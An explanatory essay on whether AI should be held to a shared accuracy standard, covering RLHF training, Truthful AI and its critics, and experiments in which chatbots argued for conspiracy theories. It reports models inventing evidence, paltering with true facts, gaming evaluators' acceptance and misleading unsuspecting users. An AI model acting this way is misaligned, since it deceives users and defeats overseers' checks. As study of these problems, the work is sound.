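# Should AI Follow a Shared Standard of Truth? Benefits, Dangers and Effects on Human Oversight

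## What it means for an AI to follow a shared standard of truth

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The chatbots that people now consult about medicine, law and history use these models. Their developers want the answers to be accurate, as do most governments and users, but no developer can train a system on accuracy directly. Somebody has to decide which statements count as accurate, put that decision into a usable form and judge the system's answers by it. An accuracy standard is the set of criteria that a society, company or government uses for this. An evaluator is any person, institution or other AI system that applies those criteria.

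Much of the vocabulary for discussing such standards comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021). The paper proposes norms or laws against AI falsehoods, with institutions to judge whether systems comply, and warns that political interests might take over those institutions.

Suppose a language model were in use in 1981, trained only on medical writing available then, and doctors of the time judged its answers. Neither the model nor the doctors would have access to later discoveries. A user asks why people get stomach ulcers, and the model answers that stress and acid cause them, as most doctors then would have said. In 1982, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, working in Perth, grew the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* from patients' stomachs, and later research traced most ulcers to that infection or to painkillers such as aspirin. Acid does injure the weakened tissue,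 so the model's answer is partly right, but it is false as an explanation of why people get ulcers.

### From training text to answer

Training begins with software adjusting the model to predict the next word across a vast body of text as well as it can. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) notes that internet text mixes factual and misleading statements, with no labels to tell the model which are which. The paper suggests that the model can pick up the difference anyway, because texts by truthful writers have features in common, and a model that learns to predict those texts learns something like a truthful "persona". In the paper's experiments on artificial arithmetic data, this depended on the structure of the data. Developers can change the mixture by dropping documents that look unreliable or adding curated ones, which already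 requires judging the accuracy of whole documents. This would not correct the error about ulcers, since the best textbooks of 1981 contained it.

The next step brings in people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe it for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have changed the recipe since, and AI systems now do part of the rating, but the principle is easy to see in the older version. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and from these rankings OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score, r. The scores follow a simple rule:

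P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win a rater's preference about 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual rankings as probable as possible. The language model then answers about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. No person rates answers at that stage, and nothing in the rule measures whether an answer is true. If the raters of 1981 prefer the acid answer, the reward model will score it higher and the language model will give it more often.

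Raters also need to know what to reward, so the standard is written into their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters that a truthful output contains accurate information and does not mislead. A summary, for example, should not add details that its source lacks, and if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise instead of hedging. For most tasks, raters were to value truthfulness over helpfulness unless the stakes were low and one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful. These instructions applied to the final evaluations of InstructGPT, but when the team collected the rankings used to train it, they told raters to put helpfulness first.

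With retrieval, the system looks up documents while it is answering and bases its answer on them. Evans and colleagues list retrieval from trusted sources, along with filtering and human feedback, among the ways to make a system more truthful. Retrieval is the quickest of these to change. If one paper on *H. pylori* is added to the approved collection, the pre-1982 model can report the bacterium the same day, without retraining.

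### Where error can enter

Between a patient's stomach and the model's sentence about it runs a chain:

facts → society's methods of inquiry → written standard → evaluators → training signal → answer

The ulcer error arises at the very start, because in 1981 nobody had yet used biopsies, laboratory cultures and clinical trials to find the cause, though all three existed. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) give a parallel from astronomy in *Truth machines*: a model trained only on European texts from before 1500 would keep the Earth at the centre of the universe and would never look for observations like Galileo's. The claim about observations is fair for a model confined to its training text, but less so for a system that can search newer documents or help to run experiments.

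The written standard can be wrong even where the science is right, because it simplifies and goes out of date. It also leaves gaps for raters to fill. The InstructGPT instructions, for example, warned against information of "questionable authenticity", so raters had to decide whose doubts counted. Raters also differ in how they apply the text. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training raters agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. This figure covers overall preference, of which accuracy was only one part, so it does not give the rate of disagreement about facts, but it does show how noisy the reward model's training data were. The reward model predicted the preferences of raters whose rankings it had not seen 69.6 per cent of the time, only a little below the rate at which raters agreed among themselves.

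Lastly, the trained model may fall short of its training signal, partly because it keeps habits learned from the original text. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests for imitative falsehoods, which are errors a model repeats because people often write them, and argues that making models larger is unlikely to fix them. Training with human feedback worked better. InstructGPT, which was built from GPT-3 using such feedback, gave truthful and informative answers to the TruthfulQA questions about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should have used only supplied material, it invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. These figures date from 2022 and are no guide to current error rates.

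Whether an evaluator can catch an error by checking a model's answers against the written standard depends on where in the chain the error occurs. The evaluator can catch a badly fitted reward model or a leftover myth this way, but would miss the mistake in the ulcer answer because the standard contains it too.

### Three things a society can share

A "shared notion of truth" may mean what most people believe, what the relevant experts agree on, or a method for checking claims that people accept even when they disagree about the results. In 1981 both the public and gastroenterologists blamed ulcers on stress and acid, so an AI model that gave this explanation would have matched both majority opinion and expert consensus. A society committed only to the method could have accepted the bacterial explanation, once cultures and trials supported it, without changing its standard.

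The majority view often differs from the expert view. When Munn and colleagues asked InstructGPT in November 2022 what colour an aircraft's black box is, they got the answer "black", which the name suggests and many web pages repeat. The boxes are usually bright orange. ChatGPT gave the correct colour in January 2023.

On other questions, experts have no consensus to follow. Evans and colleagues give the example of how minimum wages affect employment, where informed people confidently contradict each other and none of them is making an obvious mistake. They suggest that evaluators penalise overconfident statements on either side and accept suitably cautious ones. They count a question as settled if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of those who investigate it thoroughly, so their standard depends on both agreement and method.

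A standard of truth defined as a method for checking claims is hard to turn into a training signal. A contractor ranking answers cannot culture bacteria or rerun a trial, and will rely on what experts say or what seems obvious. The model is therefore likely to learn expert opinion as it stood when the answers were ranked, unless someone keeps updating the training.

### What "true" means

Philosophers have given several accounts of truth. On the correspondence view, a statement is true if it matches reality, so the 1981 explanation that excess stomach acid caused ulcers was false whatever anyone thought. On the coherence view, a statement is true if it fits into a wider system of truths, and the acid explanation fitted the medicine of its day very well. Pragmatists tie truth to what works in practice. They would find mixed support for the acid explanation, because drugs that lowered acid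 healed many ulcers, but the ulcers came back.

Evans and colleagues do not choose between theories of truth. They adopt a minimal view, compatible with most fuller theories, on which the statement "S" is true if and only if S. For example, "stress causes ulcers" is true if and only if stress causes ulcers. Because this condition does not depend on who evaluates the statement, a statement can be false even if a whole society agrees on it. We can therefore ask whether an agreed accuracy standard is wrong, which would make no sense if truth were simply what everyone agrees on.

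Munn and colleagues argue that InstructGPT's makers built several theories of truth into it without resolving the conflicts between them. Training on web text relies on a consensus theory, in which whatever the text repeats most counts as true. The demand for helpful answers is pragmatist. Raters apply a correspondence theory when they reject an answer because objects fall downwards and unicorns do not exist, and a coherence theory when they judge an unfamiliar claim by how well it fits with what else they know. Munn and colleagues call the result an "operationalization of truth", meaning that a contested idea has become a set of procedures and adjustable settings.

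Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they could not measure honesty because they had no way to read the model's beliefs. They measured truthfulness instead, by counting invented details on tasks with a fixed source text and by scoring answers to the *TruthfulQA* questions. They conceded that this captured only a small part of what truthfulness means. On the rating form, raters marked yes or no for whether an answer had made things up and scored its overall quality from one to seven. Developers can train and test a model on thousands of such entries, which they can't do with a paragraph about accuracy.

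Munn and colleagues also ran a small test in which they gave various GPT-3 and InstructGPT models the words "Two plus two equals" a hundred times and allowed a one-word reply. Among the models trained on text alone, the larger ones were more likely to answer "five", in some cases about a quarter of the time, apparently because the phrase is famous from George Orwell's novel *1984*. The answer disappeared in all but one of the models trained with human feedback. Nearly every user would want the question treated as arithmetic rather than literature, but that was still a decision the raters made.

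Munn, Magee and Arora's mapping needs a caution, because a consensus theory is a claim about what truth is, while a training procedure that relies on frequent statements uses agreement as evidence of truth, or just as a convenience. A developer can hold the minimal view of truth and still use all of these procedures as imperfect ways to find it. They do establish that the procedures differ and sometimes conflict.

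### Truthful, honest and undeluded

Evans and colleagues separate three properties that everyday speech runs together. In their notation, where S stands for any statement:

- Truthful: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ true(S)). Whatever the system states is true.
- Undeluded: ∀S (believes(S) ⇒ true(S)). Whatever it believes is true.
- Honest: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S)). Whatever it states, it believes.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and all its beliefs are true. An honest system can still state falsehoods if it is deluded. Evans and colleagues leave open whether the systems of their day have beliefs, but if the ulcer model does, it presumably believes the acid theory. In that case it is honest but deluded about ulcers, and its statement breaks the strict rule for truthfulness. Nobody can say much without ever being wrong, so Evans and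 colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. Under this looser usage, one bad answer about ulcers does not disqualify it. They reserve "honest" for systems that are completely honest, which they think may be achievable. A system that never states or believes anything meets the strict definitions of honest, undeluded and truthful, so developers also have to train for useful answers.

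A developer can satisfy a rule against an AI saying things it disbelieves by changing what it believes. This is one of the objections Evans and colleagues raise to requiring honesty instead of truth, even though honesty might seem fairer to demand. For example, a present-day antacid maker could train a sales assistant only on medical books from before 1982, when researchers found the bacterium that causes many stomach ulcers. The assistant would sincerely tell customers that acid is to blame for their ulcers, so it would pass any test of honesty even though the company had misled them.

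### When a falsehood is negligent

A rule against all falsehoods would catch the antacid company, but it would also punish unavoidable errors. Evans and colleagues adjust it in two ways. Because society does not always know what is false, the rule has to cover statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. It should also be limited to cases in which an AI system of its time could have recognised that the statement was likely to be false, since AI systems cannot always tell. A statement that meets both conditions is a negligent falsehood. Negligence depends on the information the system had access to, the ability of contemporary AI to understand the topic, and the standards of evidence that people apply in the field. The system's reason for making the statement is irrelevant.

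To apply this, evaluators could put the same question to other AI systems built for similar purposes. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band, UVB. If nearly every comparable system would have given a more accurate answer or said "I don't know", the claim was negligent. Alternatively, evaluators could train a group of benchmark systems to score statements for accuracy between 0 and 1. A statement would count as negligent if both the evaluators and the benchmark scored it below some threshold, which society could raise as the technology improved.

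All three factors count against calling the 1981 ulcer answer negligent. The model's library held nothing about the bacterium, any other system of the time would have had the same books, and the medical standards of the day supported the claim. Evaluators in 2026 can use everything learned since, so they would call the statement false, but they would still judge negligence by what was feasible when the system made it.

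The verdict changes if the same model makes the same statement in 2026, when other systems have information about *H. pylori*. The sales assistant still lacks that information, but Evans and colleagues would not accept this as an excuse for its developer. They say that a developer who should reasonably have given a system some information is plausibly as responsible as if the system had made the false statement "knowingly".

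### Truthful and credible

Every test so far relies on evaluators, who can judge only by what they know. In *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a critique of *Truthful AI*, Collman therefore proposes calling an AI "truthful" if it makes only true statements and "credible" if it rarely states egregious untruths, which in practice means untruths its evaluators can recognise. He argues that people can measure only credibility in the near future. A body that writes a standard may aim to require truth, but in practice it requires a system to satisfy whoever certifies it or rules on complaints.

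The claim that acid causes most ulcers was credible in 1981 and is not in 2026, though it was no more true then than it is now. An answer can also be close to the truth without being credible. If a model in 1981 had answered that a bacterium causes most ulcers, it would have been close to the truth, but a panel of gastroenterologists would very likely have marked it wrong. Training the model with a reward model fitted to that panel's rankings would then have taught it not to give the better answer.

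The dispute is partly about the word "truthful". Evans and colleagues know that evaluators err, and their definition allows for this by referring to statements "unacceptably likely to be false". Collman objects that they still go on to call systems "truthful" when those systems have only passed the evaluators' test. He argues that this usage obscures a practical risk, since the easiest way to meet such a standard may be to learn what evaluators accept. He also suspects that people would place more unwarranted trust in a system labelled "truthful" than in one labelled "credible", though he allows that only evidence from actual users could settle that.

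## The case for holding AI to a shared standard

An accuracy standard will contain some of the errors of its time, as the ulcer case shows, but it could still leave people better informed than no standard at all. Evans and colleagues argue that it would, provided that competent and impartial bodies run it. Their argument comes to five premises:

1. A false statement does harm whether or not people believe it.
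2. People cannot cheaply tell which of an AI system's statements are false.
3. AI systems that make fewer false statements will deceive people less.
4. High standards cost less for AI systems than for people.
5. A well-run standard does more good than it costs.

The dispute is mostly about whether fewer false statements mean less deception. The argument also assumes that trustworthy people will control the standard, so it leaves out the danger of political capture.

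### Harm with or without belief

Suppose an insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her policy does not cover an expensive but effective treatment. If she believes it, she may go without the treatment and her health may suffer. Evans and colleagues use this case to show the harm of believing a falsehood. They argue that disbelief also does harm, because people who cannot tell an AI's true statements from its false ones have to reject some of the true ones. A customer who has learned not to believe the chatbot would avoid being misled about her treatment, but she would also ignore correct information from it.

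A customer who doesn't believe a chatbot is no worse off than if it did not exist, so her loss is easy to overlook. Evans and colleagues measure that loss against what she would have gained from a chatbot she could trust. In their example from science, an AI system writes a literature review but sometimes overclaims because users rate bold answers higher. Most of the review might be accurate and even insightful, but a careful scientist could not build on any of it without checking the original papers.

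They claim only that this holds in typical cases. Some falsehoods change nothing, and a few help the person who hears them. Disbelief also does less harm when the listener can tell true claims from false ones. A pharmacist who can easily see which of a chatbot's claims about doses are wrong loses very little by ignoring those and using the rest.

### Whether people can tell, or check

True claims may be more convincing than false ones because they usually have better evidence behind them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model and then rated it again. The researchers had told the model to argue either for the theory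 or against it. In the first experiment, they used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had lost almost all its safeguards through further training.

A separate AI system with web access then rated 26.5 per cent of the model's checkable claims for the theories as false, compared with 11.8 per cent of those against them. Participants gave little sign of noticing the difference, rating the arguments for the theories 4.11 on a five-point scale and those against 3.84. They also thought the model about equally unbiased in both roles. Their trust in generative AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more when the model had argued for the theory.

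In the second experiment, which used GPT-4o with its ordinary safeguards, one participant began 49 per cent confident that the government spreads chemtrails (supposed chemical trails behind aircraft) to control behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent after the model supported the idea with invented evidence, then fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation in which the model rebutted that evidence.

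Corrections worked for most people, though less dramatically. In the first experiment, they lowered belief by 19.2 points on average and left participants 5.8 points more sceptical than when they started. People can evidently use good information when they receive it. But the researchers gave it to everyone who had heard the case for a theory, so we can't tell how many would have looked for it themselves.

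The main alternative to a shared standard is checking what an AI says. Evans and colleagues discuss this as a policy of "trust but verify" and accept that it has some merit, since confirming an answer is often easier than finding it. A user might check a claim directly or use tools that reveal how the system arrived at it. But the data needed for a check may be hard to get, and the system's reasoning may be hard to follow. The system may have discarded that reasoning, or its owner may keep the reasoning secret for commercial or privacy reasons. Even quick checks add up over thousands of answers, whereas much of the work of a standard comes at the start, in setting up the institutions.

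Chatbots that link to their sources have made some checks easier since Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021. But a link helps only if the user opens it and can judge the source, and the people who most need the check are often the least able to do it. Checking would still be needed under a standard, and Evans and colleagues expect both to play a part.

Competition between companies might also make AI more truthful. If customers prefer accurate chatbots, companies will try to build them and prove that they have, and customers will come to expect more. Evans and colleagues find this plausible but doubt that it is enough. Customers may care little about truthfulness until social norms lead them to compare products on it, and they cannot pay to avoid errors they never detect. A company also captures only part of the benefit, because its research helps competitors and a general rise in trust helps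 everyone. Evans and colleagues compare this to corruption, which still flourishes in many countries even though customers would presumably rather deal with clean firms.

That comparison shows that market pressure can fail, but not how badly it would fail for chatbots. The last of the experiments by Costello and colleagues offers more direct evidence. It tested four of the most advanced models of the time, from competing companies, with their ordinary safeguards in place. The models were instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory and explicitly allowed to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in only 21.4 per cent of conversations, and in most of the others it argued against the theory. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 88, 94 and 97 per cent, respectively. So one company had built a model that strongly resisted promoting conspiracy theories,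 although no shared standard required it, while three of its competitors were selling models that usually complied.

### Misleading with true statements

A rule against false statements would have prohibited much of what those three models produced, but it is less clear that the rule would have kept people from forming false beliefs. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes being clear, admitting the limits of their knowledge and not using true statements to mislead. They restrict their proposed standard to false statements because the wider ideal is so vague that developers would not know what it required and evaluators would struggle to apply it fairly. They expect the narrower rule to prevent much of the harm anyway.

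Collman doubts this, at least for systems whose training rewards misleading people. A sales assistant trained to close sales is one example, since misleading a customer will sometimes help. If a standard rules out lies, training will favour whatever misleading methods remain. Collman compares this to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, to win at chess without ever giving checkmate with its queen. Its opponents would lose just as often, but in other ways. Only a very strong player could exploit the restriction, and few chatbot users are that good at resisting manipulation.

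The remaining methods can work well because people draw conclusions from the fact that a system made a statement, as well as from its content. In Collman's example, a user believes a system will output "Kittens are cute" if there has been a nuclear launch. The system has information that there has been no launch, but outputs the sentence anyway. The user now believes there has been a launch, and an evaluator who checks only whether the sentence is true will find nothing wrong.

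In a more ordinary case, a customer might believe that natural remedies are always safe. A sales assistant could then sell her a risky one just by telling her, truthfully, that it is natural. Collman adds that several AI systems could together create a false impression, with each making one harmless-looking statement that an evaluator wouldn't penalise.

Newspapers can mislead people in the same way. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 links about vaccines affected Facebook users' willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation reduced that willingness more per view, but relatively few people saw them. Unflagged content that encouraged doubts about the vaccine had 46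 times the total impact, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*.

One *Chicago Tribune* story reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination and that the authorities were investigating why. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, according to the health news service CIDRAP, giving it over six times the views of all the flagged content combined. Such a story can be entirely accurate and still lead readers to believe that the vaccine killed the doctor, which nobody had established.

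People wrote these articles, and a conversation with an AI may work differently. Facebook also showed posts to fewer users after fact-checkers flagged them, so part of the gap may exist because a rule against falsehoods was working. But a rule that banned only false sentences would have allowed the *Tribune* story.

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues tried something close to an accuracy rule. They told GPT-4o, with its ordinary safeguards, to rely on accurate and truthful arguments whichever side it was on. The table shows the average change in belief, in points on the 0–100 scale, for all three versions of the model.

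| GPT-4o version | Participants | Claims for the theory rated false | Belief after arguments for | Belief after arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary safeguards | 814 | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to argue accurately | 818 | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The instruction cut the model's success in promoting conspiracy theories by more than half, but made no statistically significant difference to its success in arguing against them. Part of the drop came from the model failing to support the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but was about 64 per cent as persuasive as the version without the instruction.

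The model that had to be accurate did this with mostly accurate claims, by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Paltering also occurred in the second experiment, where the model was free to make things up. In the quarter of those conversations with the highest accuracy scores, arguments for the theories still raised belief by 11.5 points, close to the average.

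These results count against the idea that banning lies moves all the harm elsewhere. With fewer false claims to draw on, the model became less persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy theories and stayed about as persuasive when arguing against them. But Collman's chess program practises under its restriction until it has found the best remaining way to win, whereas GPT-4o was given an instruction and no training that rewarded it for persuading people under the new rule. To test Collman's objection properly, researchers would have to train a model to persuade people while obeying an accuracy rule, then measure how much of its lost persuasiveness it recovered.

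In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive on political issues also tended to make their claims less accurate. Developers who reward persuasion alone may therefore increase falsehoods unintentionally, which suggests why they might need a rule against them. The finding doesn't show what such models would do under that rule.

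The conspiracy theories were also easy cases for a standard. An automated check rated 91 per cent of them false and 2 per cent true, so a model that stuck to accepted facts would nearly always have been right. Nobody tested a standard that was wrong, as the medical standard on ulcers was in 1981.

### Asking follow-up questions

Evans and colleagues answer the problem of misleading truths with what they call truthfulness amplification, which uses a rule against clear falsehoods to expose subtler kinds of deception. A user who suspects that an AI's statements add up to a false picture can ask it, for example, whether a day of independent research would change her mind. If it clearly would, a system that obeys the standard cannot say no, and a refusal to answer would be suspicious. The customer in the natural-remedy case could ask whether natural remedies are always safe.

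One suggestion for questions that are hard to settle is an independent firm of auditors that would examine conversations and publish its verdicts. A user could then ask the AI system whether the auditors would judge the last few minutes of their conversation misleading. Once the auditors had a long enough record, that question would have a clear right answer, and evaluators could penalise a system that got it wrong.

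Follow-up questions can also catch honest mistakes. If a system has a one in ten chance of error on each of three questions about the same fact, and the errors are independent, it will get all three wrong only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But independence is a strong assumption. The model trained on 1981 textbooks would have given acid as the cause of ulcers however a user phrased the question.

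The method also relies on users being suspicious enough to ask, and users who have been successfully misled have no reason to be suspicious. The people who discussed conspiracy theories with GPT-4o thought it was about as unbiased when it was misleading them as when it was not. Collman also points out that a system with little information about a user cannot reliably avoid misleading her, because it cannot predict what she will infer. With detailed information it can predict this, but it can also predict which users will never ask, and lie only to them.

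Even a suspicious user may not know what to ask. Collman gives the example of someone saying that Steve is "the kind of guy who'd wear slippers to a baseball game". The remark will make some of a listener's guesses about Steve more accurate and others less so. Whether it misled her depends on which guesses matter to her, and she may not know which do until later.

Collman sees more promise in having specialists question a system on everyone's behalf before its release. Evans and colleagues also suggest this, perhaps with the help of AI. After release, it might be enough for a few users to catch a system lying, as long as the penalties are heavy. If a developer gains G from each lie and users detect a fraction d of them, the developer loses more than it gains on average once the penalty for each detected lie exceeds G / d. If users detect one lie in a hundred, the penalty has to be more than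 a hundred times the gain. Such penalties deter only lies that evaluators can recognise, so they do nothing about a misleading truth that no user thinks to ask about.

### Why AI could face a stricter rule than people

Few people would accept a rule against every negligent falsehood in their own speech, since it would cover white lies and many ordinary mistakes. The law usually applies only when a speaker meant to deceive or caused harm, while reputation and social disapproval discourage other falsehoods. Evans and colleagues doubt that these controls will work as well on AI. It is often unclear what a language model intends, if anything, and a bad reputation may not deter it. The company behind it can plausibly claim that a lie was an accident. Companies can also now use software to lie on a large scale, which used to require the help of many employees, any of whom might go to a journalist.

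Proponents also expect a strict rule to be easier to follow and enforce for AI than for people, and to do less harm. Developers may eventually build systems that avoid falsehoods more consistently than people can, and that refuse to lie even when their owners tell them to. Evaluators can test a system before its release and record its statements afterwards, while checking people this way would require constant surveillance. A person who loses the freedom to lie also loses some privacy and free speech, and a chatbot would lose much less of either.

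Parts of this case have held up well. Costello and colleagues used an AI system to rate 95,707 claims from their first three experiments, so large-scale evaluation is clearly feasible, at least against what a web search can find. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a developer can build in some resistance to instructions to mislead. The comparison with human freedom looks weaker. A record of what a chatbot said is also a record of someone's conversation, often about their health or money, though Evans and colleagues suggest that automated evaluation could protect some of that person's privacy. The more people write with AI, the more a limit on what AI may state also limits what they can easily write. A stricter rule for AI than for people also gives AI systems, or their owners, a reason to pass the systems off as human.

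### What a standard is worth and what it costs

Accurate AI can correct false beliefs people already hold. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain it to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence tailored to their reasons. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. The tailored conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent. The first of the two experiments followed people up two months later, and the effect was still there. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true and the remaining 0.8 per cent misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

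*Science* later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the screening rules in the paper's text did not match those in the published analysis. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of the original 2,190, and the reduction in belief was still about 20 per cent. That is a large effect for a short conversation, but *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, in Science News, pointed out that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo was also accurate without a shared standard, so the experiments measure what accurate answers can do, not what a standard would add.

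Evans and colleagues suggest that truthfulness standards might be worth tens of billions of dollars a year, even if they contribute only marginally to AI's economic benefits. They start from a consultancy's estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion a year to the world economy by 2030. A 0.1 per cent share of that would be $15.7 billion, but nobody knows the true share, and they offer their figure only as a rough sense of scale.

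Their distinction between narrow and widespread use is more helpful. Scientists could benefit from a few truthful systems in a few laboratories, answering uncontroversial questions, but making voters better informed would require truthful systems almost everywhere, answering questions on which powerful groups disagree. The case for a standard is therefore easiest to make in specialist fields, where the political risks are also lowest.

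A standard might prevent falsehoods that do some good. Fiction is the easiest case, because nobody objects to false statements in a story and an AI system can make clear when it is telling one, or when it is simplifying an explanation for a child. Evans and colleagues add that the warning has to accompany the story, so a system could not use it to excuse a falsehood a week later. Labelling fiction removes the falsehood, but Collman notes that a novel can still change what readers believe about the real world without making any claims about it.

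Other falsehoods help only if the listener does not recognise them as false. An AI assistant might lie to protect its owner's medical history or a whistleblower's identity, and a therapist's assistant might lie to stop a patient from harming himself. Evans and colleagues would often have the system refuse to answer instead. It would have to refuse consistently, because if an assistant says its owner is not ill when she is healthy but declines to comment when she is ill, its refusal reveals the illness.

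Consistent refusal works better for medical records than for white lies. An assistant that won't comment on bad haircuts must also keep quiet about good ones, which most users would find tiresome. Evans and colleagues suggest narrow exceptions, perhaps with a court order, for cases where a lie is the only option, such as undercover police work. The system would still have to be truthful about when it might lie. These measures would prevent much of the loss from forbidding lies, though each exception would also make it easier to ask for more.

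Compliance, certification and enforcement also cost money. Evans and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with other ways of avoiding AI falsehoods, such as checking every important statement. They propose raising the threshold for negligence gradually, which would also keep the standard from pricing most uses of AI out of the market. Where a falsehood could do great harm, they would accept that some uses must wait. A standard that is expensive to meet but cheap to evade would put the most careful companies at a disadvantage, so the expected penalty for breaking the rules has to exceed the cost of following them. People might also act on a certified system's answers with less hesitation, which would make its rare errors more damaging.

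Evans and colleagues suggest that penalties should rise sharply with the severity of a falsehood, meaning how far it is from the truth and how obvious the error is to an informed person. Collman objects that the most severe falsehoods in this sense may do less harm than subtler ones. Hardly anyone would believe that the United States has three billion people, but some might believe a figure of 370 million.

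He gives a calculation to show what could go wrong. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a large, obvious error or a small, subtle one, each with a low probability p, and each error would do the same expected harm h. The penalty is four units for the large error and one for the small. The developer can halve the chance of either error only by doubling the chance of the other. It will pay the least by halving the large one:

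expected penalty: 4(p/2) + 1(2p) = 4p, down from 5p

expected harm: h(p/2) + h(2p) = 2.5ph, up from 2ph

The developer's penalties fall by a fifth while the harm to users rises by a quarter. Collman does not think this exact situation is likely, but the same thing can happen to some degree whenever penalties do not match the harm. Evaluators could avoid it by basing penalties on the damage a statement did. But Evans and colleagues chose to judge the statements themselves because tracing damage takes far more evidence, so this fix would give up some of the savings they expect from a standard for AI.

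## When accepted answers and true answers differ

Suppose a panel of evaluators grades a language model's answers to 100 factual questions, and the panel is right about 95 of them. The model has trained on far more text than the panel could read. At its best it would answer 99 correctly, including four of the five that the panel gets wrong. Its developer trains it to give the answers that the panel accepts.

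The panel answers 95 of the 100 questions correctly, and the model's best answers match the panel's on all 95. The model is also right on four of the five questions that the panel gets wrong. Both are wrong on the last question, and if they give the same wrong answer, the panel will give the model 96 marks. The model would get 100 by copying the panel's answers, so training pushes it towards copying.

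| The model's answers | Accepted by the panel | True |
|---|---|---|
| Its own best answers | 96 | 99 |
| Copies of the panel's answers | 100 | 95 |

The developer sees a four-point improvement, but the model now gives four fewer true answers. The panel could have learned only from those four, since it already had the other 95 right.

This loss depends on the evaluators making the same mistakes. If each evaluator instead got a random one in twenty questions wrong, the true answer would still get about 95 per cent of the votes, and training would favour it. The loss also depends on the model being able to answer better than the evaluators. A model that started with 80 right would gain from the same training and might reach 95.

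Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, wrote in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that training on human judgements would probably make models much more truthful. But he already saw signs of this approach breaking down in WebGPT, an OpenAI model that looked up references for its answers.

Once a model understands a subject better than its evaluators do, it can make claims they cannot check. Evans and colleagues point out that penalising these claims deprives users of the model's better understanding, while accepting them lets the model lie freely. In 2021 they did not think this was a problem yet, because a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost any question, but that view is much harder to maintain in 2026.

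### Repeating common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA*, the 2021 test for misconceptions that models copy from human writing, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Questions that some people would answer wrongly were first tried on the largest version of GPT-3, and those it consistently got right were removed, which left 437. Another 380 were written in the same spirit but not tried on the model first. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. It also claimed that coughing can help stop a heart attack.

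The best model in the original tests gave true answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person who had internet access and about two minutes per question. The model's score was inflated because "No comment" counted as true. Only 21 per cent of its answers were both true and informative, against 87 per cent of the person's. Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest in one family, GPT-Neo/J, was 17 per cent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth of its size. Because the questions were chosen to expose a weakness, these scores are a poor guide to how often the models were wrong in ordinary use.

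*TruthfulQA* is itself a small accuracy standard, since the same people wrote the questions, supplied the reference answers and marked the results. For 100 of the questions, they asked an outside researcher to pick the true answer from a pair, and the researcher disagreed with them on seven. They suspected that some of the seven were the researcher's mistakes. But *HalluLens* (2025), which introduces a later benchmark, notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. A model would have to repeat those answers to get full marks.

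*TruthfulQA* scores have risen since 2021 but become harder to interpret. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that a small classifier could nearly match the best models on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. It used test-taking tricks such as picking the odd one out. In response, a new version of *TruthfulQA* offered one true and one false answer to each question, and current models come close to the human score on it. But another team then trained a small language model that chose the true answer 83 per cent of the time without seeing the questions.

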